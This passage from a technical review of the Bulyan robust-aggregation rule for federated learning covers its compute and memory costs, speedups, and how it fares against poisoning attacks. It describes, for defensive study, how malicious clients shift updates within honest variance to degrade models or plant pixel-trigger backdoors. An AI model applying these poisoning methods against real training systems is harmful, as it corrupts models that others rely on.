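At four bytes per number, the 100 updates in the example occupy 400 GB. Under Bulyan, the server has to keep every update until the last one arrives, since any of them may end up in the selection set. The exact median also requires the server to keep them all. A server that takes an average needs only 8 GB, enough for two vectors, because it can add each update to a running total as it arrives and then delete it.

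The server can split the updates across several machines instead of holding them all in one machine's memory. A squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so each machine can take a slice of the parameters and compute a partial sum for each of the 4,950 pairs of updates. One machine adds up the partial sums, runs the selection passes and sends the others the list of selected updates. Each machine can then run the coordinate-wise stage on its own slice. The server can also start computing distances before the slower clients' updates arrive.

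Computing the distances takes little time on current hardware. Each coordinate of each distance takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition, so the example needs about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations. A processor that sustains 10¹³ operations per second would finish in a second or two. Receiving 400 GB over a 10-gigabit link takes at least 320 seconds, but a server that only averages has to receive the same data.

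Training on the clients can take far more computation than calculating the distances on the server. A common estimate for training language models is six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, a client that trains the billion-parameter model on a million tokens would perform 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, 400 times as many as the server needs for all the distances. If seven laboratories trained all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model, the distances would require about 1.5 × 10¹² differences, less than a third of the number in the billion-parameter example. Memory would be the greater difficulty, because the seven updates would occupy almost 2 TB.

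These estimates assume an efficient implementation. Overheads measured in real systems have been larger, partly because the models were small and partly because operation counts poorly predict how long a computer takes to find a median.

### Measured times

Damaskinos and colleagues published the most detailed early measurements in 2019. Their system, AggregaThor, adds robust aggregation to Google's training software, TensorFlow. They tested it with 19 clients and one server, using ordinary processors and a 10-gigabit network, with f set to 4 and no attackers. They trained a small image classifier with 1.75 million parameters, and each client used batches of 250 images.

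Plain TensorFlow took 3 minutes and 9 seconds to reach half its final accuracy. Multi-Krum took about 3¾ minutes (19% longer) and Bulyan about 4½ minutes (43% longer). Robust aggregation accounts for only part of the extra time, because AggregaThor was 7% slower than TensorFlow even with plain averaging. Damaskinos and colleagues attribute the overheads to computing time rather than loss of data, because with batches of 250 even the median needed no more rounds than plain averaging.

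They also measured the share of running time spent on aggregation, which was 27% for Multi-Krum, 35% for the median and 52% for Bulyan. If the rest of a round took equally long under each rule, Bulyan's aggregation took about three times as long as Multi-Krum's. Their Bulyan used Multi-Krum as its base rule and measured distances only in the first pass, so most of the extra time presumably went on averaging updates and on the coordinate-wise stage. The 52% share is hard to reconcile with the overhead of 43%, because aggregation that takes up 52% of a round should roughly double its length. The paper does not explain the difference.

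The overhead depended on the number of clients and the model. With up to six clients, every TensorFlow-based version processed batches at the same rate. With more clients, the rates diverged, and Bulyan scaled poorly. It did better with ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, because the clients spent far longer computing gradients than the server spent combining them. Raising f made aggregation faster, since Bulyan then makes fewer passes and selects fewer updates.

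El-Mhamdi and colleagues later timed Multi-Bulyan on a graphics processor, an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. They filled the updates with random numbers, set f to the largest value that Bulyan allows, and ran each test seven times, averaging the five times closest to the median. Multi-Bulyan was faster than the median function in PyTorch, another widely used training library, when there were few clients:

| Parameters | Most clients at which Multi-Krum beat PyTorch's median | Most clients at which Multi-Bulyan beat it |
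|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 million | 15 | 13 |
| 10 million | 17 | 15 |

One implementation of Multi-Bulyan could not handle 24 or more clients because the processor ran out of the fast memory that its computing units share. This limit came from the program and the hardware, not the algorithm.

The comparison reflects PyTorch's median more than medians in general. A graphics processor runs threads in groups, typically of 32, that all execute the same instruction. Measuring distances suits this design because every thread subtracts, multiplies and adds in the same order. The usual ways of finding a median suit it badly because each comparison between values determines the next step, so threads in the same group soon have to execute different instructions.

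*Garfield* avoids the problem with a median built from a routine that sorts three numbers without branching. In a test with 10 million parameters on the same model of graphics processor, this median took about as long as plain averaging, which needed around 8 milliseconds for fewer than 15 clients. The times for Bulyan and Multi-Krum rose with the square of the number of clients. Multi-Bulyan's advantage over the median therefore came from a slow implementation of the median.

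Newer tests show similar results. *SpectralKrum* (2025) reports that Bulyan took a mean of about 402 milliseconds per round on the hardware it used, and that median-based rules were significantly slower than Krum-based ones. Anyone choosing a rule for speed should time the actual code. For the doctoral thesis *Practical Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Rouault (2022) implemented many of these rules in both PyTorch and TensorFlow, tested them on systems ranging from a single graphics processor to networks of many machines, and released the code.

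Aggregation may not be the main source of overhead in a complete system. *Garfield* reports that, in each round of training ResNet-50 on CPUs, communication caused more than 75% of the overhead and robust aggregation about 11%. Some of its set-ups use several copies of the server to guard against a malicious one, which adds messages that Bulyan does not need. But even with a single trusted server, training was between 69% and 492% slower than in the unmodified libraries on CPUs, depending on the model, and between 5% and 219% slower on GPUs. The overhead rose with model size at first and then levelled off, because communication came to account for most of it.

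### More rounds or larger batches

Bulyan also makes statistically inefficient use of the clients' updates, and a faster server does not change that. With 39 clients and f = 9, the published version averages only three of the 39 values in each coordinate and discards the other 36, even if every client is honest.

As with the plain median, the waste is smaller than it looks from these numbers. If honest noise is normally distributed and the 21 selected updates behave like a random sample, Bulyan's output is about as noisy as an average over 14 clients. Each client would then need batches nearly three times as large, not 13 times, to match the noise of an average over all 39.

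El Mhamdi and colleagues measured this effect in 2018 with these settings and no attackers. Bulyan came close to plain averaging with 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. These are ordinary batch sizes, so the effect need not be serious for such models. However, the researchers compared accuracy at one fixed round, 250 on MNIST and 350 on CIFAR-10. That does not show how many extra rounds Bulyan would need to catch up, and it can hide a slowdown if both runs have already levelled off.

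El-Mhamdi and colleagues give Multi-Bulyan's speed relative to plain averaging as (n − 2f − 2)/n, assuming that the number of rounds is inversely proportional to the number of gradients the server averages. With 100 clients and f = 24, the relative speed is one half, so training takes twice as many rounds. With f = 9, it is 80%, and training takes 25% more rounds. Since Bulyan requires at least 4f + 3 clients, the relative speed is never below 3/7, its value for seven clients and f = 1.

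A higher f reduces the server's work in each round but makes the aggregate noisier, so training may need more rounds. Damaskinos and colleagues saw both effects in AggregaThor. When they raised f from 1 to 4, Bulyan reached a given accuracy slightly sooner, because the faster rounds more than made up for the extra noise, while Multi-Krum took slightly longer. In a federation of phones or hospitals, where the clients do most of the work and communication is slow, extra rounds are likely to matter more than the server's time.

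Larger batches can make up for the discarded updates, but clients with little data may not be able to provide them, and they may not be enough for larger networks. *Garfield* reports that robust versions of its training system lost up to 10% in final accuracy with ResNet-50. The tests used Multi-Krum and in some cases several servers, so the figure does not measure Bulyan's own loss. However, Multi-Krum keeps more of the clients' updates than Bulyan does, and the loss suggests that results on MNIST are too optimistic for larger networks.

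### Grouping clients before aggregation

The server can reduce the number of pairs by combining updates before it compares them. *DETOX* (Rajput, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this by randomly dividing the clients into groups of, say, three and having all the members of a group compute a gradient on the same data. Honest members therefore send identical vectors, and the server keeps whichever vector has a majority. An attacker has to control two of the three clients in a group to corrupt its vote.

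In the experiments, 45 clients, five of them Byzantine, formed 15 groups. With random grouping, an average of 0.43 of the 15 votes would be corrupt, and never more than two. Even if the server compares every pair of votes, it makes only 105 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of clients would take 990.

The server then splits the votes into larger groups. In the theory, it averages the votes within each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. If the number of groups stays small, the server's computation falls from O(n²d) to roughly O(nd). In the experiments with Bulyan, Rajput and colleagues reversed the order, applying Bulyan within each group and averaging the results, because this withstood attacks better. Their theorems on accuracy therefore do not cover the version they timed. Their analysis also covers only the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed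 mean as the robust rule.

The tests ran on Amazon's cloud with two image classifiers, while the Byzantine clients sent reversed gradients. With DETOX, Bulyan reached set levels of accuracy 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 to 2 times as fast on CIFAR-100, a similar problem with 100 kinds of object. It did so even though each client processed 96 images per round instead of 32. DETOX sped up the coordinate-wise median even more, about fivefold on CIFAR-10 and more than tenfold on CIFAR-100, which again suggests that the original median code was slow.

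DETOX is of little use for federated learning in its present form. The server must own the training data and give several clients the same examples, which federated learning does not allow. Rajput and colleagues leave a privacy-preserving version to future work.

### Shorter vectors

Another approach keeps all the pairs but compares shorter vectors. A Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform multiplies each update by a random matrix to produce a vector with k numbers instead of d, and with high probability it keeps squared distances within a factor of 1 ± ε. The required k depends on the desired accuracy, not on d, so a vector of a billion numbers can shrink to a few thousand.

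Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, apply this to Krum, the geometric median and Bulyan. The server projects the updates, uses the short vectors to decide how much weight each client deserves, and then applies the weights to the full updates. The theorem requires

k ≥ (18/ε²) · (n + 2 ln(2/δ))

where δ is the probability of failure. With 100 clients, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, k is about 8,000. Measuring all 4,950 distances then takes 4 × 10⁷ differences instead of 5 × 10¹². The price is a larger error bound, since the part due to attackers grows by a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which is 3 here. Reducing ε to 0.1 lowers the factor to 1.22 but raises k to about 199,000.

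To project the updates with a dense matrix, in which every entry is non-zero, the server performs k multiplications for each number in each update. That is 8 × 10¹⁴ multiplications in the example, 160 times the number of differences the projection was meant to save. Because the theorem always sets k above 18n, a dense projection always takes more computation than it saves. Zuo and colleagues therefore use a sparse matrix, most of whose entries are zero, and give the total computation as O(nd). They report speedups of orders of magnitude on standard image problems.

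Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, show that the time and memory a projection needs depend heavily on the type of matrix. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, they estimate that a dense projection to half the original length would take 12 seconds on a graphics processor and tens of terabytes of memory. A structured version, which applies two small random matrices to each layer, took 6.5 milliseconds and used at most 92.5 MB. Their defence compares each client with a trusted reference gradient and doesn't use Bulyan, but the same transforms could be used in Bulyan's selection passes.

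Comparing updates on a random sample of parameters is simpler and faster still, at 3.8 milliseconds in the same test, but it does not reliably preserve distances. If two updates differ in only one of a billion parameters and the server samples a million, it will miss the difference 99.9% of the time. Zuo and colleagues object to sampling because an attacker can hide an error among the parameters the server skips. A very sparse projection has a milder form of the same weakness. If the matrix has on average only one non-zero entry per parameter, placed at random, about 37% of parameters have none and do not affect the comparison.

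These shortcuts are less dangerous for Bulyan than for Krum. Zuo and colleagues list Bulyan among the rules that give each client a single weight, but only its selection stage does this. The server must still run the coordinate-wise stage on the original values, because projection mixes the parameters together. The limit on each coordinate does not depend on how the server picks the selection set, so approximate distances cannot break it. The error bound for projection does not cover the coordinate-wise stage, so any guarantee for Bulyan as a whole would also have to come from that stage.

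A server can also replace the updates with other kinds of summary. LiBRA uses the models' responses to test inputs, while Mahdavi and colleagues use a short list of statistics for each update, such as its length, the share of that length in each layer and the proportion of values near zero. Computing these statistics takes O(nd) time, and the server then discards clients whose statistics are unusual. On small models, they found that Krum's pairwise distances remained manageable and that total running times were sometimes comparable. They did not time Bulyan, which they wrongly describe as running several rules in parallel. Pairwise distances are a more serious obstacle when cryptography hides the updates from the server, and *PRoVeFL* (2026) reports prohibitive delays for Krum in large deployments of this kind.

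### Training only part of the model

The simplest way to reduce Bulyan's computation for large models may be to have clients train only adapters, which are small matrices added to a model whose original parameters are frozen. Many projects now fine-tune large models this way. Clients send updates only for the adapters, so d is the number of adapter parameters rather than the size of the whole model.

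Mahdavi and colleagues tested this with 50 clients and an image model of 22 million parameters, of which the clients trained and sent 220,000. They leave timings on models with billions of parameters to future work. Bulyan would need 1,225 distances whether clients sent all the parameters or only these, but the number of coordinate differences would fall from 2.7 × 10¹⁰ to 2.7 × 10⁸, and the memory for the updates from 4.4 GB to 44 MB. Computation grows linearly with d for every rule discussed here, so each would need about 100 times less, and Bulyan would still need more than averaging by the same ratio. The attacker's leeway under Krum also shrinks with √d, here by a factor of ten if the noise per parameter stays the same, which leaves less for Bulyan to remove.

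## Attacks and tests that compare Bulyan with simpler rules, since 2019

Bulyan limits how far an attacker can move any one parameter, but it allows a small movement in all of them at once. Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg exploited this in *A Little Is Enough*, the year after Bulyan appeared. In their tests, Bulyan lost more accuracy than its coordinate-wise stage used alone, and plain averaging lost the least. Bulyan does better against some later attacks, but in nearly every comparison a simpler rule matches or beats it.

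### Small shifts in every coordinate

In this attack, all the malicious clients send the same vector. Each of its coordinates differs from the honest mean by a set number of standard deviations, small enough that some honest clients are farther from the mean. As in the 2018 attack, if the data are i.i.d., the attacker can estimate what it needs to know about the honest updates from its own clients' data.

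In the earlier example of a model with 10,000 parameters and an honest standard deviation of 0.1, the one-coordinate attack of 2018 could add an error of 10 to a single parameter. A shift of 0.1 in all 10,000 parameters also has a length of 10, so Krum's distance measure does not distinguish the two. Bulyan's coordinate-wise stage removes the error of 10 but has no basis for removing a value one standard deviation above the mean, because about 16% of honest values are higher.

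Baruch and colleagues first measured the effect of such shifts when every client applied them and no defence was in place. A shift of one standard deviation lowered the best accuracy from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10. Half a standard deviation lowered it to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to honest clients' updates varying more on harder problems, which makes a standard deviation a bigger step.

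They then compared aggregation rules with 51 clients and the two network designs from the original Bulyan tests. On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The reported drops must be percentages of the 59.6% accuracy reached without an attack, since a fall of 66 percentage points would put accuracy below zero. The table converts them to accuracies and adds an estimate of how far each rule's output moves, assuming normally distributed noise, ten malicious clients and f = 10.

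| Rule | Estimated shift of the output, in standard deviations | Reported drop | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.2 | 28% | 43% |
| "Trimmed mean" | 0.5 | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8 | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 66% | 20% |

Krum's accuracy of 20% is almost what the model reached when every client applied the shift, which suggests that Krum chose a malicious update in most rounds. Even with only 5% malicious clients, Krum's accuracy fell by a third.

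The "trimmed mean" in this test is the average of the n − 2f values nearest the median, which is Bulyan's coordinate-wise stage applied to all the clients. Comparing it with Bulyan therefore nearly isolates the effect of the selection passes, which the 2018 experiments did not do. Under this attack, the passes made the result worse. The four rules ranked in the same order on MNIST, where 12 of the 51 clients were malicious and shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations.

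### How selection helps the attacker

The malicious updates are identical, so they have lower Krum scores than the honest ones. Each pass of Krum therefore selects a malicious update until at most one is left.

With 12 attackers among 51 clients, the published version of Bulyan selects 27 updates. If these include the updates from all 12 attackers, the attackers' share rises from 24% of the clients to 44% of the selected updates. Baruch and colleagues give the latter share as up to 48%, apparently by doubling the original share.

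In each coordinate, the server then averages only the three values nearest the median. The median of 27 values is the 14th, and the attackers' value is higher than about 84% of honest values, which is 12 or 13 of the 15 in the set. The median is therefore the attackers' value in roughly seven coordinates out of ten. The three averaged values are then all copies of it, so Bulyan returns exactly what the attackers sent.

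Plain averaging does better because it dilutes the shift. In the MNIST test, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations by 24% of the clients moved the average by only 0.36 standard deviations. Averaging is still not a defence, because a single client can set the average to any value. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know the server's rule could use one client to wreck a plain average and the rest for the subtle attack.

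The same small shifts can also plant a backdoor. In one test, 12 of 51 clients trained the model to give one fixed label to any image with a bright square in its corner, while keeping their updates within about 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor worked on 84.3% of marked images under Bulyan, 95.1% under Krum, 80.7% under the coordinate-wise stage alone and 7.3% under plain averaging. Bulyan had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images, at 51.9%. But on MNIST, a stronger version of the backdoor worked on every marked image under averaging, with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy.

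### The early-stopping reply

El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who invented Bulyan, reply in the Multi-Bulyan paper that the attack succeeds only near convergence, where the variance condition no longer holds. They argue that early stopping already protects against it there, because practitioners keep the best model so far. On this view, the attack would matter only if it blocked progress early in training.

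The attack does not contradict the theorem. With 51 clients and f = 12, the theorem's condition requires the gradient to be about 23 times as long as the typical honest error. When this condition holds, a shift of one standard deviation in every coordinate, which has the same length as that error, would be less than 5% of the gradient's length and would do little harm. The scale of the damage suggests that the condition failed for much of the training, not only at the end.

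Early stopping does not seem to have helped. In the procedure that Baruch and colleagues describe, the server tests the model after every round and returns the most accurate version. This gives early stopping the best possible chance, because the server picks the best round with the same test data used to measure the result. If the attack had worked only near convergence, the best CIFAR-10 model under Bulyan should have been nearly as accurate as the unattacked one, but it was only half as accurate.

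Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *FedGraM*, where they recorded the highest accuracy that each rule reached at any point in 2,000 rounds. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, Bulyan's highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.0%, compared with 67.6% for plain averaging. Early stopping therefore could not have raised Bulyan's accuracy above 42.0% in this test. The experiments in the Multi-Bulyan paper include no attack, so they provide no evidence against this result.

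### Attacks from 2020 to 2022

Later attackers also stayed close to the honest updates but aimed more directly at undoing progress. In an attack that Fang, Cao and colleagues published in 2020, the attacker works out which way honest training is moving each parameter and pushes it the other way, using values at or just beyond the edge of the honest range. They designed versions for particular aggregation rules, and Wu and colleagues use the trimmed-mean version because it also works well against other rules.

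In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced two attacks that push a malicious update backwards from the honest average as far as a distance limit allows. Min-Max keeps the malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum instead limits the malicious update's total distance to the honest updates. In 2022, Cao and Gong described an attacker who needs no training data and adds fake clients that all pull the model towards the same useless model.

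Wu and colleagues tested Bulyan against all of these. In their main experiments, they used 500 clients, a tenth of them malicious, and sampled 50 at random in each round. The table gives the best accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with the data divided fairly evenly among the clients. In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients follow the normal training procedure but use wrong labels.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Geometric median | Multi-Krum | Bulyan |
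|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | 67.6 | 57.6 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 42.0 |
| Fang and colleagues | 39.0 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 72.5 | 68.5 |
| Min-Max | 49.8 | 65.3 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 69.3 |
| Min-Sum | 23.6 | 67.3 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 43.5 |
| Fake clients | 30.0 | 61.7 | 68.0 | 73.0 | 68.4 |
| Label flipping | 73.1 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 |

Label flipping barely affects plain averaging here, so the last row shows roughly how much accuracy each rule loses when there is little to defend against. Bulyan loses about six percentage points. Its accuracy under the Fang, Min-Max and fake-client attacks is slightly higher than under label flipping, which suggests that it resisted all three and that most of the loss comes from the updates it discards. Multi-Krum also resisted them and discarded fewer updates.

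Min-Sum is the only attack in the table where combining two kinds of rule clearly helps. Multi-Krum and the geometric median favour updates with a small total distance to the others, which Min-Sum produces, and both did worse than plain averaging. Bulyan's coordinate-wise stage seems to have removed part of the damage after its selection stage accepted malicious updates. But the trimmed mean, which has no selection stage to exploit, did 24 points better than Bulyan.

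Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, Bulyan did worse than both Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, and it also fell behind on two other datasets. On house numbers from street photographs, Bulyan reached 62.4% accuracy, while the other four rules stayed above 87%. On CIFAR-100, it reached 9.9%, against 20.0% for the trimmed mean and 28.9% for Multi-Krum.

Bulyan's loss of accuracy apart from attacks was also larger on CIFAR-100. Under label flipping, it reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for plain averaging. The attackers can hardly explain this 14-point gap, since plain averaging included every update they sent.

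### Comparing what models do: LiBRA

In their October 2026 tests of LiBRA, Tijani and colleagues also compared how Bulyan and simpler rules perform against attackers who do not try to hide.

In LiBRA, a client summarises its model after training by computing a fingerprint. The client starts with ten images of random noise for each class and adjusts each image over 1,000 steps of gradient descent to maximise its model's score for that image's class. It then runs the images through the model, records the scores for all classes, and averages them over the ten images of each class. With ten classes, the fingerprint is a ten-by-ten table, however large the model is.

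The server calculates Krum scores from the distances between fingerprints, selects clients by those scores, and combines their actual updates as usual. The Bulyan version, Bulyan-Lite, keeps the coordinate-wise stage unchanged, so Bulyan's limit on each coordinate still applies.

A summary this small can work because Krum uses only the order of the scores, which can stay the same even if the distances change. To check this, Tijani and colleagues ranked the same clients by full updates and by fingerprints during a backdoor attack. A malicious client ranked as more distant than an honest one at least 99.3% of the time with full updates and at least 98.8% of the time with fingerprints.

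### Bulyan's failure against a one-pixel backdoor

The main tests used i.i.d. data and 100 clients, 25 of them malicious. Each round sampled 10 clients for most rules and 12 for the two versions of Bulyan. Exactly two of the sampled clients were malicious in every round, so Bulyan faced a slightly smaller malicious share. Krum kept one update, Multi-Krum kept three and Bulyan kept six.

Tijani and colleagues trained one network on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and two on CIFAR-10 (a plain convolutional network and the larger ResNet-9). Of their four attacks, two planted backdoors triggered by a mark of one or nine pixels, and two trained the model to confuse certain classes. They counted a rule as resisting an attack if the attack succeeded less than 40% of the time, averaged over the last ten of 100 rounds. One of the 12 combinations of network and attack does not count, because the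 attack failed even against plain averaging.

Krum, Multi-Krum and all three fingerprint versions resisted the attacks in the remaining 11, and Bulyan did so in ten. The median and the trimmed mean did so in only five, because they failed against every pixel backdoor, with attack success rates from 86% to nearly 100%. The table shows results for the one-pixel attack. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary images and then the attack's success rate, both in per cent. With ten classes, chance would produce a success rate near 10%.

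| Rule | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, plain network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 89.9 / 94.0 | 82.0 / 98.4 | 82.8 / 99.9 |
| Median | 89.6 / 85.8 | 78.2 / 90.0 | 81.8 / 95.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.5 / 87.8 | 81.9 / 98.7 | 82.9 / 99.8 |
| Krum | 87.6 / 9.9 | 71.4 / 10.6 | 70.7 / 10.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.0 / 10.1 | 77.4 / 10.4 | 77.2 / 10.7 |
| Bulyan | 89.4 / 10.1 | 71.9 / 52.8 | 77.7 / 10.7 |
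| Bulyan-Lite | 88.8 / 9.9 | 74.9 / 10.2 | 76.6 / 10.5 |

These results are the opposite of those in *A Little Is Enough*, where selection did harm, probably because these attackers only trained on mislabelled images and did not scale or disguise their updates. Each update as a whole differed enough for Krum to detect it, but the change in each parameter was apparently small enough to get past a median.

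The failure on the plain CIFAR-10 network began in Bulyan's selection stage. Under the one-pixel attack, Bulyan chose at least one malicious client in 24 of the 90 final rounds that Tijani and colleagues checked across all three networks, while Krum and Multi-Krum never did. Bulyan's coordinate-wise stage offers little protection against this kind of backdoor once a malicious update reaches it, as the results for the median and the trimmed mean show.

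Choosing more updates makes selection harder, and a theorem in the same paper shows by how much. Suppose that no two honest updates are more than Δ apart, that every malicious update is at least (1 + γ)Δ from every honest one, and that r updates remain in a pass. An honest client's Krum score is then at most (r − f − 2)Δ². A malicious client has at most f − 1 accomplices, so at least r − 2f − 1 of its neighbours are honest and its score is at least (r − 2f − 1)(1 + γ)²Δ². Krum is certain to choose an honest client if

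(1 + γ)² > (r − f − 2) / (r − 2f − 1)

With f = 2 and ten clients, Krum's single pass rejects malicious updates only if they are at least 10% farther from the honest ones than the honest ones are from each other. This threshold rises to 16% in Multi-Krum's last pass, when eight updates remain, and to 23% in Bulyan's last pass, when seven remain, even with the reduced number of passes that Tijani and colleagues used.

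Bulyan's overall accuracy was close to Multi-Krum's on Fashion-MNIST and ResNet-9, but about five points lower on the plain CIFAR-10 network under all four attacks. Replacing full updates with fingerprints made little difference to Bulyan's accuracy. Bulyan-Lite was more accurate than Bulyan in five of the 11 combinations and less accurate in the other six.

### What the fingerprints save and what LiBRA leaves untested

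For ResNet-9, a full update has about 49,000 times as many numbers as a fingerprint, but the measured time savings were far smaller. Selecting among ten clients took 29.7 milliseconds with fingerprints, while Krum took 57.7 milliseconds on the smallest network and 242.3 on ResNet-9. Fingerprints were therefore 1.9 to 8.2 times faster. With so few clients, most of the time is spent starting each comparison rather than doing the arithmetic. Tijani and colleagues did not time Bulyan.

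Fingerprinting adds much more time for the clients than it saves the server. With ResNet-9, each client spent 18.8 seconds producing a fingerprint, on top of 24.1 seconds of training, and the server saved about 0.2 seconds. On Fashion-MNIST, the fingerprint took more than twice as long as the training. Using fewer steps would shorten the fingerprinting, and in earlier trials 100 steps worked about as well as 1,000 on the two smaller networks.

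A stronger reason to use fingerprints is that they let the server choose clients without reading their parameters. Bulyan-Lite gets only part of this benefit, because the server still has to read every selected client's parameters for the coordinate-wise stage.

The evidence against Bulyan here is also limited, because its one failure comes from a single random seed. Three repeats of that run all ended above the 40% threshold, but they differed only because of small variations in hardware and software, so they do not show how often another sample of clients would produce the same failure.

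The tests also did not include attacks on the fingerprints themselves. Each client computes its own fingerprint, so a malicious client could send a false one. It could also look for a harmful update that leaves the fingerprint unchanged. With 4.9 million parameters and only 100 numbers to match, it would have many possible updates to choose from. Tijani and colleagues leave both possibilities to future work.

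### Tests that are hard to compare

*SpectralKrum* reports Bulyan's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when clients hold very different kinds of images. Averaged over all rounds, it was 39.0% without an attack and between 33.8% and 42.5% under six attacks. Some attacked runs did better than the unattacked one, so most of the lost accuracy seems to come from Bulyan itself. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were more accurate than Bulyan in every case. But Bulyan needs 11 clients to guard against two malicious ones, and each round had only ten, two of them malicious in the attacked runs.

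Shome and Eiers (2026) went much further beyond Bulyan's limit in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, making nine of 25 clients malicious when Bulyan's guarantee covers at most five. This test is relevant to an operator who cannot limit the number of attackers, but a failure in it would not contradict Bulyan's theorems.

The same name can also refer to different rules. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) describes its "Bulyan" as computing Krum scores once and averaging the updates with the lowest scores. This procedure is single-pass Multi-Krum, so the paper's results are not evidence about Bulyan.

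The effect of a given attack also varies between tests. *PoCQ* (2026) reports that plain averaging had the highest accuracy on unequal data under both the *A Little Is Enough* attack and the Fang attack, with four attackers among 20 clients. It attributes this to the attacks staying within the normal range of updates, so that accepting them reduced accuracy less than occasionally rejecting an honest client. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the Fang attack cut the accuracy of plain averaging to 39.0% with only a tenth of the clients malicious. Their version of the attack can send values outside the honest range, which may explain the difference.

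### Which rule did best under which attack

The table compares Bulyan with the standard rules in each study: plain averaging, Krum, Multi-Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean. The last column gives the difference in accuracy in percentage points. For backdoor attacks, a rule could count as best only if it kept the attack's success rate below 40%.

| Attack | Test | Best standard rule | Bulyan compared with it |
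|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts in every coordinate | *A Little Is Enough*, CIFAR-10 | Plain averaging | 14 lower |
| Small shifts in every coordinate | Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Geometric median | 28.5 lower |
| Fang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 4.0 lower |
| Min-Max | Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Geometric median, just ahead of Multi-Krum | 4.2 lower |
| Min-Sum | Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 23.8 lower |
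| Fake clients | Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 4.6 lower |
| Label flipping | Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Plain averaging | 5.9 lower |
| One-pixel backdoor | Tijani and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | Multi-Krum | 0.4 higher |
| One-pixel backdoor | Tijani and colleagues, CIFAR-10, plain network | Multi-Krum | 5.5 lower, and the backdoor succeeded |
| One-pixel backdoor | Tijani and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | Multi-Krum | 0.5 higher |
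| Reversed updates | *SpectralKrum*, CIFAR-10, very unequal data | Geometric median | 10.7 lower |

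## Momentum, unequal data and newer measures of robustness, since 2020

The attacks that damaged Bulyan most use malicious updates that fall within the spread of honest ones, so a stricter aggregation rule has little basis for rejecting them. Since 2020, researchers have worked more on narrowing that spread before the server aggregates the updates, and they have changed how they measure a rule's robustness. Most of this work tests Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean, but not Bulyan.

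### Client-side momentum

Momentum is an old way of speeding up gradient descent by averaging gradients over successive rounds. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used it as a defence by having the clients do the averaging. In round t, a client computes its gradient g_t as usual, but sends

m_t = μ · m_{t−1} + (1 − μ) · g_t

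where μ is a fixed number such as 0.9. The update m_t is a weighted average of all the client's gradients so far, with the most weight on recent ones.

Each gradient comes from a fresh mini-batch, so the errors partly cancel. After enough rounds, the variance of m_t settles at (1 − μ)/(1 + μ) times that of a single gradient. With μ = 0.9 this ratio is 1/19, so the typical error is 4.4 times smaller. With μ = 0.99 the error is 14 times smaller. Averaging shrinks the true gradient much less, as long as the model changes slowly and successive gradients point in similar directions. The ratio of noise to gradient therefore falls, much as it would if each client used batches 19 or 199 times as large, but with almost no extra computation.

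In the running example of 10,000 parameters, μ = 0.9 cuts the honest clients' standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.023 per coordinate. The largest error that one attacker can get past Krum in a single parameter falls from 10 to 2.3. Bulyan's limit on each coordinate is proportional to the same standard deviation, so it tightens by the same factor. With 39 clients and f = 9, the gradient length that the variance condition requires falls from 18.3 to 4.2 times the typical error of a single mini-batch.

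The drawback is that m_t is out of date. With μ = 0.99, half the weight falls on gradients at least 69 rounds old, computed on models the server has since updated. If the true gradient swings back and forth, averaging also cancels part of the signal. High momentum therefore calls for a low learning rate.

Whether the clients or the server apply momentum matters with Krum, a median or Bulyan, because momentum at the server smooths the output only after an attack has got past the aggregation rule. It makes no difference with plain averaging, because the server can average over clients and rounds in either order. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* adds that nobody had analysed server-side momentum with robust aggregation.

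El Mhamdi and colleagues tested client momentum in 736 training configurations with two attacks and six defences, running each configuration five times. In cases where an attack lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, momentum consistently raised accuracy, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%. The paper covers Bulyan, but these totals pool all six defences, so they do not show how much momentum helped Bulyan or whether it helped Bulyan more than it helped a plain median.

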